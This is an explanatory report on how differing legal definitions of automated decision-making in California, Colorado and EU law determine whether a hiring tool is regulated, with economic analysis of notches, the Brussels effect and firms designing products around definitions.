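# How differing legal definitions of automated decisions affect what AI developers build

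## What is definitional drift, and how can firms respond to it?

Definitional drift is change in what a legal term covers as lawmakers, agencies and courts copy, amend and interpret it. Laws on AI and automated decisions apply only to systems that meet their written definitions, which differ from place to place. Drift matters to companies that build and use these systems because a phrase added to a statute can bring a product under the law, or remove it, even if the product hasn't changed.

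California and Colorado, for example, both regulate "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning software that makes decisions about people or feeds into them, under rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose an employer uses a program to score job applicants, and a recruiter reads each score alongside the application before choosing whom to interview. Colorado's law covers the program if the score carries more than trivial weight and affects the outcome. California's rules don't cover it if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, examines it together with the other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the two thresholds "vastly different". California's rules also apply only to businesses with more than about $28 million in annual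 revenue or above certain levels of data processing, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

### What a definition does

A definition of this kind determines whether a law's other duties apply. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer whose program meets the definition must notify applicants of it. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the program's role in the decision in plain language within thirty days. The applicant can also ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. An employer whose program doesn't meet the definition has none of these duties, and the law has no middle tier for programs that nearly qualify.

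Most definitions have three parts: the technology, its role in the decision, and the kind of decision. In Colorado, the technology is anything that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that helps someone make a judgment about an individual. It must "materially influence" a "consequential decision", which is one about a matter such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. California's term is "significant decision", and its slightly shorter list leaves out insurance and public benefits. A system must meet all three parts for the law to apply, so a firm can stay outside the law by avoiding any one of them.

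### How definitions spread

Few drafters write a definition from scratch. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, drew on interviews with legislative staff and found "striking repetition" in the wording of laws that had quite different goals. Drafters reused definitions whole, altered them lightly or combined them, often with little sight of the assumptions that came along. The editors trace almost every definition in existing or proposed law to one of four lineages, each a family with a common ancestor:

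- "Artificial intelligence", as the US Congress defined it for the Defense Department in 2018. The text strings together five overlapping descriptions, from systems that learn from experience to systems designed to "think or act like a human". Later laws often adopt it unchanged, by reference.
- "AI system", from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. This family turns on what a system can do and how autonomously it does it. The European Union's AI Act belongs here.
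- "Automated decision system", from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2019 and that never passed. Here the effect on a decision matters, and the technique hardly does. California's ADMT rules descend from it.
- "General-purpose AI", from the EU's AI Act, for models that others can adapt to many uses. Some laws in this family pick out the largest models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them.

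Drafters also mix the families or switch between them. Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, used OECD wording and regulated "high-risk" AI systems. In 2026, before the act had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a law on automated decision-making technology (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The handbook presents its family tree as a best interpretation, and the tree is probably more reliable on which texts resemble each other than on who copied whom.

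The term "automated decision system" shows how much a definition can change when it is copied. In the 2019 bill, it meant a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, the term covered any software, system or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Winters, Cavello and Richardson give some of the reasons in the handbook's entries on these definitions. The old phrase described software as if it were a person making up its mind, and "computational process" left lawyers room for creative readings of "process". The drafters deliberately made the new wording broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, since a spreadsheet can determine who gets a loan. They narrowed the scope in other parts of the bill, such as its list of critical decisions.

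In the same entries, Winters and colleagues warn that, under the 2019 wording, a firm could avoid the bill's requirements by describing its process as less automated than it was. They based this prediction on the bill's text, and it was never tested because the bill did not become law.

An early draft from the CPPA, California's privacy agency, then added an adverb to the 2019 verb, covering technology that would replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The final text of September 2025 covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so it no longer covers the recruiter's score. Colorado's 2026 law does cover the score, because it includes outputs that "make, guide, or assist" a decision.

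### Drift between places and drift over time

Drift between places leaves a firm facing several definitions at once. The differences do not always run in the same direction as in the opening example. California and Colorado exempt the same fourteen ordinary technologies, including firewalls, spell-checkers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets. California exempts them only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking", while Colorado attaches a condition only to spreadsheets. A database that automatically rejects every applicant without a driving licence could therefore count as ADMT in California but be exempt on the face of Colorado's text.

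A definition can drift without any change in wording if its words are loose enough to have several meanings. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a Wayne Law Review article, Weitzel collected one hundred AI policies from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and sorted the words of each definition by hand. Thirty-two of the policies don't define AI at all. A quarter of the jurisdictions use a definition that would count a sundial as AI. Several texts apply to any "engineered" system, which, read literally with a dictionary, means one designed and built using scientific principles, and sundial makers use the principles of astronomy.

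The sundial figure describes how definitions are worded, and it overstates what any company faces. Weitzel notes that other elements of a definition can narrow a broad element. The collection was drawn from news reports, tracking services and law-firm alerts, is not presented as complete, and includes national strategies that are not binding. The word "system" creates a more practical difficulty, because forty-eight of the policies use it and none defines it. Weitzel imagines an app that hires outdoor workers and relies on a separate weather app to estimate how many are needed. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. If the weather app is part of the same "system", its makers may have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, perhaps without knowing that the hiring app exists.

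Regulators and judges settle such questions in their own jurisdictions, and sometimes late. In late October, two months before Colorado's law was due to start, Crenshaw (2026) was still disputing how the state's rules should presume "material influence" in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Courts now have a larger role in US federal law because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended their practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Aspen editors conclude from the decision that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the text.

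Drift over time changes the definition that applies to a product already on sale or in development. A company that spent 2025 preparing for Colorado's rules on "high-risk" systems was preparing for a law that no longer exists. Drift over time can also cause the other kind, because a copy can stay fixed while the original changes. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and in 2020 Congress put nearly the same wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD revised its definition to include "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs, but the American statute still has the old wording. In the handbook's entries on these definitions, Custis, Walker and colleagues think that the statute can still be read to cover generative AI, but that the absence of the verb "generate" leaves room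 for the opposite reading. They also found that a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office used an even older definition, the 2018 defence one.

Copying a definition also copies its faults. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and read more than eighty regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most of the official definitions back to the OECD's, and found that its successive revisions had made it even less clear where an AI model ends and the system around it begins.

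### Developers and deployers

That boundary matters because different companies owe different duties. The EU's AI Act sets separate obligations for model providers, system providers and system users. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene output, and attributed the fault to the application rather than the underlying model.

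American state laws more often use two roles, the developer who makes a system and the deployer who uses it on people. In Colorado, the deployer must give people notices, explanations and an opportunity for human review. The developer's duties are to the deployer. It must document the program's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, announce material updates, and keep records for at least three years. The developer has these duties only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the program for use in consequential decisions, so its sales brochures and contract terms help determine whether it has them.

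Developers and deployers also have different ways to stay outside a definition. California's exclusion for decisions with human involvement depends on what the recruiter knows, does and has the authority to do. The developer can make review easier with a clear screen and an explanation of the score, but it cannot guarantee that anyone reviews the score. The deployer controls its staff but usually cannot change the software.

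### The possible responses

Neither state's rules are in force yet, so nobody has observed how companies behave under them. Firms can respond in five broad ways, and can combine several.

One response is to build a single product that meets the strictest law and sell it everywhere. This is harder when the laws differ in more than one respect. Colorado's law covers more programs, but California's rules are stricter for the programs they cover. They require a fuller notice in advance and, with some exceptions, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A single product for both states would have to combine Colorado's scope with California's requirements.

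A firm can instead offer a different product in each jurisdiction or withhold its product from some. Weitzel points to AI companies that have skipped the EU market and blamed uncertainty about its law, but acknowledges that industry leaders might have complained about any regulation, however well written.

Minimum compliance means doing only what the law requires, or only what regulators are likely to enforce. Colorado's attorney general has told businesses that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this statement is not binding, but a firm could still use it to judge how little it needs to do.

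Designing out of scope means changing a product, or its description, so that the definition no longer covers it. The seller of the scoring program might remove the score and have the software only summarise each application, since Colorado exempts tools that merely organise or present information for human review. Lawyers call conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision". Removing the score would arguably serve the law's purpose if recruiters then read the applications for themselves, but it would be avoision if the summaries steered them as firmly as the score did.

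Finally, a company can leave its product unchanged and press lawmakers or regulators to change the definition. In July 2026 the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to tighten its threshold, citing California's higher one. California had narrowed its own definition after commenters objected that the draft would cover calculators and spreadsheets, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

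## Would the same hiring tool be covered everywhere?

The same hiring tool would not be covered everywhere, even if one employer used it the same way in every office. Suppose a company with offices in Los Angeles, Denver and Berlin advertises a job in each city. An outside vendor's software, trained on records of past hires, scores and ranks the 200 applicants for each job. A recruiter reads the ranking, opens some of the applications and chooses ten people to interview. The company has thousands of staff and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, so no law exempts it for being small.

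Five sets of rules could apply to this tool, and New York City's Local Law 144 would be a sixth if the company hired there. California's civil rights rules on automated hiring and the EU's AI Act cover the tool regardless of what the recruiter does. Colorado's act covers it unless the company can show that the recruiter relied mainly on other information. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's ADMT regulations, coverage depends on how the recruiter treated each applicant, so the tool can be covered for one applicant and not for another.

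### Where the recruiter's part decides the matter

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Losing a job opportunity meets this threshold, since the regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply where the recruiter opened an application and weighed it, since the decision then rested on more than the ranking.

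The recruiter saw only a rank for the applicant placed 140th, so that applicant could argue that the software alone made the decision. The vendor may also face legal liability, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when others draw strongly on it.

If Article 22 of the GDPR covers an employer's decision, that decision must be necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. An employer whose decision falls outside Article 22 still has the GDPR's other duties, because the software processes personal data.

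The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would loosen the contract ground by letting an employer rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would make a fully automated shortlist easier to justify without changing which shortlists count as fully automated. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, but in May the law firm Legance (2026) described the GDPR changes as in a stalemate. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from June, contrasts these changes with the package's AI provisions, on which negotiators had reached a provisional deal. Until an amendment passes, the original wording of Article 22 applies.

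California's ADMT regulations draw a similar line and define it more precisely. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement requires the recruiter to know how to use the output, review it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide otherwise.

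A trained recruiter who is free to depart from the ranking meets the requirements on knowledge and authority, but the review requirement is harder to meet. For the person ranked 140th, the most obvious "other relevant information" is the application itself, which nobody read. On a literal reading, the tool is ADMT for applicants the recruiter passed over on rank alone, but not for those whose applications the recruiter studied. No court has tested this reading.

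The regulations also cover only decisions that result in the "provision or denial" of a job or other listed benefit. Rejecting applicants before the interview denies them the job, but inviting them to interview does not yet provide one. The regulations therefore probably matter more to the 190 people the recruiter rejected than to the ten who got an interview.

A company that the regulations cover must explain on request how it used the output. It must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but according to Zweifel-Keegan, this duty does not apply if the company uses a hiring tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A vendor that can document those two points spares its customers the most disruptive duty in the regulations.

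### How much the score weighs in Colorado

A ranking that a recruiter reads before choosing easily meets Colorado's "make, guide, or assist" wording, so coverage there depends on whether the ranking "materially influences" the choice. The statute lists ranking and scoring among the ways output can affect an outcome, but it does not specify how much weight makes the output a "non-de minimis factor". The attorney general may clarify that by rule.

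In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for when a factor is de minimis. Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and would not become so merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", and could qualify where independent information had played a "significantly larger role".

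The choice between Standard 1 and Standard 2 can determine whether the law covers the hiring tool. If the recruiter glanced at the score but read the application closely and relied mostly on it, Standard 1 would probably cover the tool and Standard 2 probably would not. The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the choice. Standard 2 is further than Standard 1 from the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", so a court could conclude that it narrows what the legislature enacted.

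Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if the output scored or ranked the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objected that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software.

The department adopted its rules on 19 November, and the adopted presumption seems to be broader in one respect. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the new text, which presumes material influence when an output ranks or scores a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The conditions no longer include agreement between the score and the decision, but an employer can use disagreement as evidence to rebut the presumption.

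The rules include a similar hiring example, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The employer has to show that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise.

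That list is close to California's three requirements, with time added. The two states' rules differ much less than the verbs in their definitions suggest ("assist" in Colorado and "replace" in California). A recruiter who satisfies California's test has done most of what an employer needs to rebut Colorado's presumption, but the employer must be able to prove it. For the person ranked 140th, the company could show little of this in either state.

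A company that cannot rebut the presumption must give each rejected applicant the act's thirty-day explanation. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated system produced a score and that it counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The example suggests that the department regards equal weight as enough for material influence. The draft would also have required the employer to disclose the score itself if it was a principal reason for the rejection.

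Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employment law firm's reading of the August draft, warns that an employer who cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision fails the disclosure duty. Most employers can explain a score only if the vendor built the software to show its reasons, so the employer's duty also puts pressure on developers to design tools that way. The new law's other duties are lighter than those in the 2024 act it replaced. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it no longer requires impact assessments, risk management policies or reports to the attorney general about discrimination risks.

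### Where the recruiter makes no difference

California has a separate set of rules on automated hiring under its employment discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act. The rules define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, a phrase also used in the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability bill in Congress. A ranking facilitates the recruiter's choice of whom to interview, so the rules cover the tool for all 200 applicants, however carefully the recruiter reads their applications.

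The rules combine this wide definition with narrower duties, and do not require a notice or an opt-out. They confirm that an employer breaks discrimination law if its automated system discriminates on a protected ground such as race, sex or disability, and they require employers to keep the system's data for four years. They also treat a firm that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, so a software vendor that does the screening as a service can be liable.

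If a recruiter in Los Angeles reads every application, the tool therefore falls outside the California privacy agency's regulations, but the state's civil rights rules still cover it. A company that checks only one of the two definitions could easily be wrong about which rules apply.

Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends on how the software works and what the vendor intends it for. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions and recommendations. Software that learned from past hires which applicants to prefer does this. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

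Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, including because they don't materially influence decisions. The exemption covers four kinds of minor work: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of something a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparing for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify. A listed system that profiles people is never exempt. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, as the ranking tool's score does. The vendor therefore couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that a ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment.

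A vendor with a better claim to the exemption must still register its system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty for systems that providers consider exempt, but Legance reports that the May agreement reinstated it.

Human involvement can take a tool out of the scope of California's ADMT regulations, whereas the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Training the recruiter to question the ranking could therefore take the tool out of scope in Los Angeles, while in Berlin it would help the company comply with a law that covers the tool anyway.

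### Changing the facts

The table shows the original facts and five variations. Each variation changes only what its row describes.

| Facts | GDPR Article 22 | California ADMT regulations | Colorado act | California civil rights rules | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads the ranking and opens some applications | Arguable for unopened applications, otherwise no | Probably yes for unopened applications, otherwise no | Presumed yes; rebuttable for opened applications | Yes | Yes |
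| Recruiter invites the top ten and opens nothing | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter reads every application | No | No | Presumed yes, but the employer can probably rebut | Yes | Yes |
| Software applies a fixed point formula | As in the first row | As in the first row | Probably as in the first row; no for some spreadsheets | Yes, except for some spreadsheets | No |
| Employer has four staff and little revenue | As in the first row | No | As in the first row | No | Yes |
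| Employer is a secular nonprofit | As in the first row | No | As in the first row | Yes | Yes |

All five laws are likely to cover the tool when the recruiter opens no applications. The recruiter's choice is then a formality, which is unlikely to stop a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22. The recruiter also doesn't meet California's review requirement for any of the 200 applicants. Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney describes them, address almost the same case, in which an employer loses its rebuttal if the manager picks whoever the software ranked first and consults no other material.

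The result changes in Colorado if the recruiter reads the applications and never looks at the ranking, because the presumption concerns output that the employer reviewed. But under the August draft, the presumption also applied to output that screened the information reaching the decision-maker, so the software's design still matters. If the software shows the recruiter only applications that scored above 70, the score has shaped the decision even though the recruiter never saw it.

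If a recruiter reads every application seriously and can depart from the ranking, the tool falls outside Article 22 and California's ADMT regulations. In Colorado, the reading gives the company grounds for rebuttal, but the company needs records of what the recruiter looked at and for how long. The vendor can help by logging which files the recruiter opened, in what order, and whether the recruiter overrode the ranking. The company's staff still have to read all 200 applications, which it presumably bought the software to avoid.

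#### A fixed point formula

Suppose the company replaces the trained model with a formula its managers wrote, which gives five points for a required licence and two for each year of experience, then ranks applicants by total. The AI Act no longer applies. Its preamble excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically, because such systems make no inferences. It would be less clear whether the Act applied if software had learned the weights from past hires, although the Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude some simple statistical methods from the Act's definition of an AI system.

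Neither the American laws nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires inference. A formula still counts as "automated processing" under the GDPR and as "computation" under California's ADMT regulations. Whether those two cover the tool still depends on the recruiter's role.

In Colorado, coverage can depend on the type of file that holds the formula. The Colorado General Assembly excluded spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. The vendor's web application has no such exclusion, even if it does the same arithmetic. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-off rules, arguing that they exercise no discretion of their own. The interim draft did not go that far, but it allowed an employer to cite consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against the presumption. This helps a company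 that rejects everyone without a licence before anybody looks at the scores.

California's civil rights rules exclude spreadsheets, calculators and databases unless they make a decision about an employment benefit. A spreadsheet that adds up points for a recruiter to consider could stay outside the rules. The rules apply if the spreadsheet automatically rejects everyone below a threshold.

The formula may not be better for applicants. It can penalise career breaks as severely as a trained model does, and the civil rights rules would treat the resulting discrimination the same way. But a vendor that switches to the formula is no longer subject to the most demanding of the five regimes.

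#### A small employer, a nonprofit or a freelance job

A business below the revenue threshold in California's ADMT regulations can still be covered if it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A firm with four staff will usually do neither, but a recruitment platform with modest revenue could handle enough applications to qualify. The regulations generally don't apply to nonprofits, whatever their size.

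The civil rights rules apply to employers with five or more employees, including nonprofits other than religious ones. Colorado's act has neither limit. It exempts many health-care organisations and treats regulated insurers as compliant in their insurance business, but neither provision covers hiring, so a Denver hospital that uses the tool to recruit nurses has the same duties as any other employer. Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk classification have no exemption for small employers or nonprofits.

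Coverage also depends on whether the company is hiring employees or contractors. Colorado's act covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it would not apply if the company used the tool to choose freelance contractors. California's ADMT regulations expressly include independent contracting.

The vendor can therefore take its product outside the high-risk part of the AI Act by changing the software. No change to a ranking tool is certain to take it outside California's ADMT regulations or Article 22, because whether they apply depends on what the customer's recruiter does. The civil rights rules are hard for either the vendor or the customer to avoid as long as the product ranks applicants.

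### When each rule applies

Only two of the five bind the company in December 2026. Article 22 has applied since 25 May 2018, and California's civil rights rules have applied since 1 October 2025. California's ADMT regulations start to apply on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's act covers decisions made on or after the same day, but its rules are less settled. The act required the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on 11 August and a comment period ending on 26 October. The department adopted its text on 19 November. Staney wrote on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

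Even after the hold ends, only the attorney general can enforce the act. Unless a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, the attorney general's office must first give it sixty days to correct any violation the office considers correctable. A company that expects leniency therefore has some reason to do little in January, although the duties apply from the first day.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 7 May the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records that the deal set fixed dates, including one for the employer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them. For hiring tools, the date is 2 December 2027. The governance software vendor Monitaur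 already advises insurers to prepare for that month.

A vendor that sells the ranking tool in all three cities has eleven months between the two American start dates and the European one. Evidence on Colorado will come slightly later. From January 2028, the state's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought against developers and against deployers, and how many correction periods it has offered them.

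## When does it pay to change a product because of a definition?

A firm gains by changing a product to suit a definition when the change costs less than complying with the duties it removes. The cost includes the engineering and any drop in what customers will pay. For example, some employers would probably pay less for the hiring tool if its vendor replaced the ranking with plain summaries. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying taxes and energy rules, where lawmakers also have to define categories of products.

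### Rules that depend on a secondary feature

Lawmakers often want to change one feature of a product but base the legal requirement on another. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) gives the example of American fuel economy standards. The standards are meant to save fuel, but since the early 2010s a car's target has depended on its footprint, the rectangle between its tyres, with easier targets for larger cars. Efficiency standards for refrigerators also let larger models use more energy, and several American laws, including the Clean Air Act, exempt firms below a certain size.

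In Ito and Sallee's notation, *e* is the feature that lawmakers want to change, here fuel economy, and *a* is the secondary feature, here size. A product complies if

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where κ is a constant and σ(a) is the part of the target that varies with size. If λ is the cost of meeting one more unit of the target, the rule has the same effect as two subsidies. One pays λ for each unit of fuel economy. The other pays −λσ′(a) for each unit of size, where σ′(a) is the slope of the target. The slope is negative for cars, so the rule rewards size. Suppose an extra square foot lowers a car's target by half a mile per gallon, and each mile per gallon would cost the maker $100. Adding the square foot is then worth $50 to the maker, even if no buyer wants it.

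Ito and Sallee show that the resulting waste grows roughly with the square of the subsidy and is greater where firms can easily change the secondary feature. Software firms may be especially responsive, since rewriting a scoring rule is usually easier than redesigning a car.

The EU AI Act's inference test is a secondary feature like the footprint, since it exempts a fixed scoring formula that can reject people just as unfairly as a trained model. Human involvement, the test in California's ADMT regulations, is harder to classify because a recruiter who really reviews an application may prevent some of the harm. Ito and Sallee acknowledge that regulating a secondary feature can make sense if regulators can't measure the harm directly and the feature is correlated with it.

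Attribute-based rules can also help by spreading the cost of compliance more evenly. Under a flat standard, a Honda Accord would need a much larger improvement in fuel economy than a smaller Volkswagen Jetta. If carmakers can trade credits for exceeding their targets, as they have in the United States since 2012, trading evens out the costs without adjusting targets for footprint. None of the laws that might cover the hiring tool allows such trading. An exemption for small employers can therefore be worth having even if it gives some firms a reason to stay small, though by Ito and Sallee's reasoning it should not even out costs completely.

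### Notches

The footprint schedule slopes smoothly, so a slightly larger car has a slightly easier target. Most legal definitions have a jump instead, which economists call a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of tax design, describes an American tax credit for retirement savings. It paid a married couple 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits if their income was $30,000 but only 20% if it was $30,001, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

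Notches also arise where the law sorts products into categories. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. In Chile, where panel trucks were taxed less than cars, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) describes an American excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, which led manufacturers to make them 17.9 inches long.

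Gillitzer and colleagues model a market in which the tax rises once a product has more than a set amount of some feature. Buyers who wanted less than that amount don't change what they buy. Those who wanted slightly more settle for a product exactly at the limit, and those who care most about the feature pay the higher tax. The model therefore predicts many products just inside the limit and few just outside it. This pattern is called bunching, and Ito and Sallee found it in the weights of Japanese cars.

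The same reasoning suggests that a vendor will remove a score from its tool if the score is only a minor convenience, since doing so costs little. A vendor whose customers pay mainly for the ranking will more likely accept the legal duties, because removing the ranking would cost more than complying. Slemrod points out that legal tests for such categories almost always involve several features but end in a yes-or-no ruling. A firm can therefore look for the feature that is cheapest to change.

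Lawmakers have reasons to accept notches. Gillitzer and colleagues argue that a legislature can't set a separate rate for every product, and that a rule based on features automatically assigns new products to a category. If the legislature can use only a few rates, the best system will generally include notches. In *Notches* (1984), Blinder and Rosen found in simulations that notched taxes and subsidies can outperform the usual proportional ones. Slemrod, however, concludes that notches are worse than smooth schedules unless they save administrative costs or make the rule easier to notice. Both exceptions could apply to human involvement, since a regulator would struggle to measure it on a scale and adjust an employer's duties to match.

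### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

The theory of notches explains why a firm might change a product to escape a rule. A rule can also spread to places that never adopted it. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this name to the spread of EU rules through global markets. The idea builds on the "California effect", an older term for the influence of California's strict standards on products sold in other American states. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions:

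- Market size. The more a firm sells in the regulating market compared with elsewhere, the more it will spend to stay there. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU and largely ignored its directive on recycling old vehicles, while Korean and Japanese makers adapted to it.
- Regulatory capacity. The jurisdiction needs the expertise to write workable rules, and the power to punish firms or shut them out.
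- Strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so only the strictest has an effect abroad.
- Targets that cannot move away. Shoppers stay in Europe when its product rules tighten. Capital can leave, so a European tax on financial transactions might drive trading to other financial centres.
- Products that firms cannot split by market. This can be for legal, technical or economic reasons.

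A firm obeys a rule in the market that made it because the market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, and the targets of the rule can't move elsewhere. Whether the firm also follows the rule in other markets depends on whether it can split its product, which Bradford considers the most important condition. A merger can't legally be split between markets. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal failed even though American regulators had approved it. An internet company may be unable to separate its European data for technical reasons, and a chemicals manufacturer may find that a second production line costs more than the laxer rule saves. By contrast, film distributors split DVDs by region, and employers offer different holidays in different countries. Bradford thinks firms are unlikely to follow a rule elsewhere when customising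 is cheap.

If two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, as California and Colorado are, a firm that can't offer a separate version of its product in each may have to do more than either requires.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report on the European Commission's draft AI Act, compares the costs of selling one compliant product everywhere with those of keeping a separate version for the EU. A firm that stays in the EU pays the fixed cost of complying either way. If it sells the compliant product elsewhere, it also bears any extra cost per sale and may lose customers to rivals whose products don't comply. If it keeps two versions, it must pay to build, maintain and document both. The cost of a second version depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. A chatbot company can easily show a notice only to European users, but if compliance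 required a fundamental change to the underlying model, the company might have to maintain two models.

The report's decision tree gives a firm three options: leave the EU, sell one compliant product everywhere, or sell separate versions. It assumes the rule covers the product. Bradford's condition about immobile targets has the same limitation, because a firm can change a product to fall outside a definition without leaving the market. The hiring tool's vendor can't move its Berlin customers, but it can sell them a fixed formula that the AI Act doesn't cover.

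### Burk's case for some avoidance

European rules on genetically modified crops led some producers to change what they grew and others to avoid the rules. Bradford describes American farmers who would have had to keep modified and unmodified crops apart from planting to shipping. Some instead grew only the modified varieties that the EU had approved, wherever they planned to sell them. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how seed companies avoided the rules.

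EU law requires prominent labels on products from crops altered with recombinant DNA, which makes targeted changes to a plant's genes. Farmers also need approval to plant these crops, and Burk counted only one approved application in two decades. Seed companies turned to using radiation or chemicals to cause random genetic changes in seeds, then selecting plants with useful traits, such as tolerance of weedkiller. The resulting crops are genetically modified in the ordinary sense, but the strict rules don't cover them. Burk sees no sign that they are safer, and producers had to withdraw some because they contained higher levels of natural toxins, such as cyanide.

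Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls this innovation perverse because firms use their ingenuity to escape a rule, possibly at greater risk to the public. The crops are an imperfect example of regulation causing invention, since breeders were using radiation decades before the EU regulated genetic modification. The rules probably made an old technique more attractive.

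Burk nevertheless argues that some avoidance is useful. Regulators will never close every loophole, and patent law already benefits from a similar kind of avoidance. A patent's written claims define what competitors may not copy, so they have a reason to "invent around" the claims and may come up with something better. For Burk, what matters is whether a firm's effort produces a real innovation or only gets past the wording. A vendor that replaces an opaque model with a simple formula might give applicants something they can understand and challenge. If the formula merely reproduced the old model's rankings, the vendor would have spent money to get around a legal definition without helping applicants.

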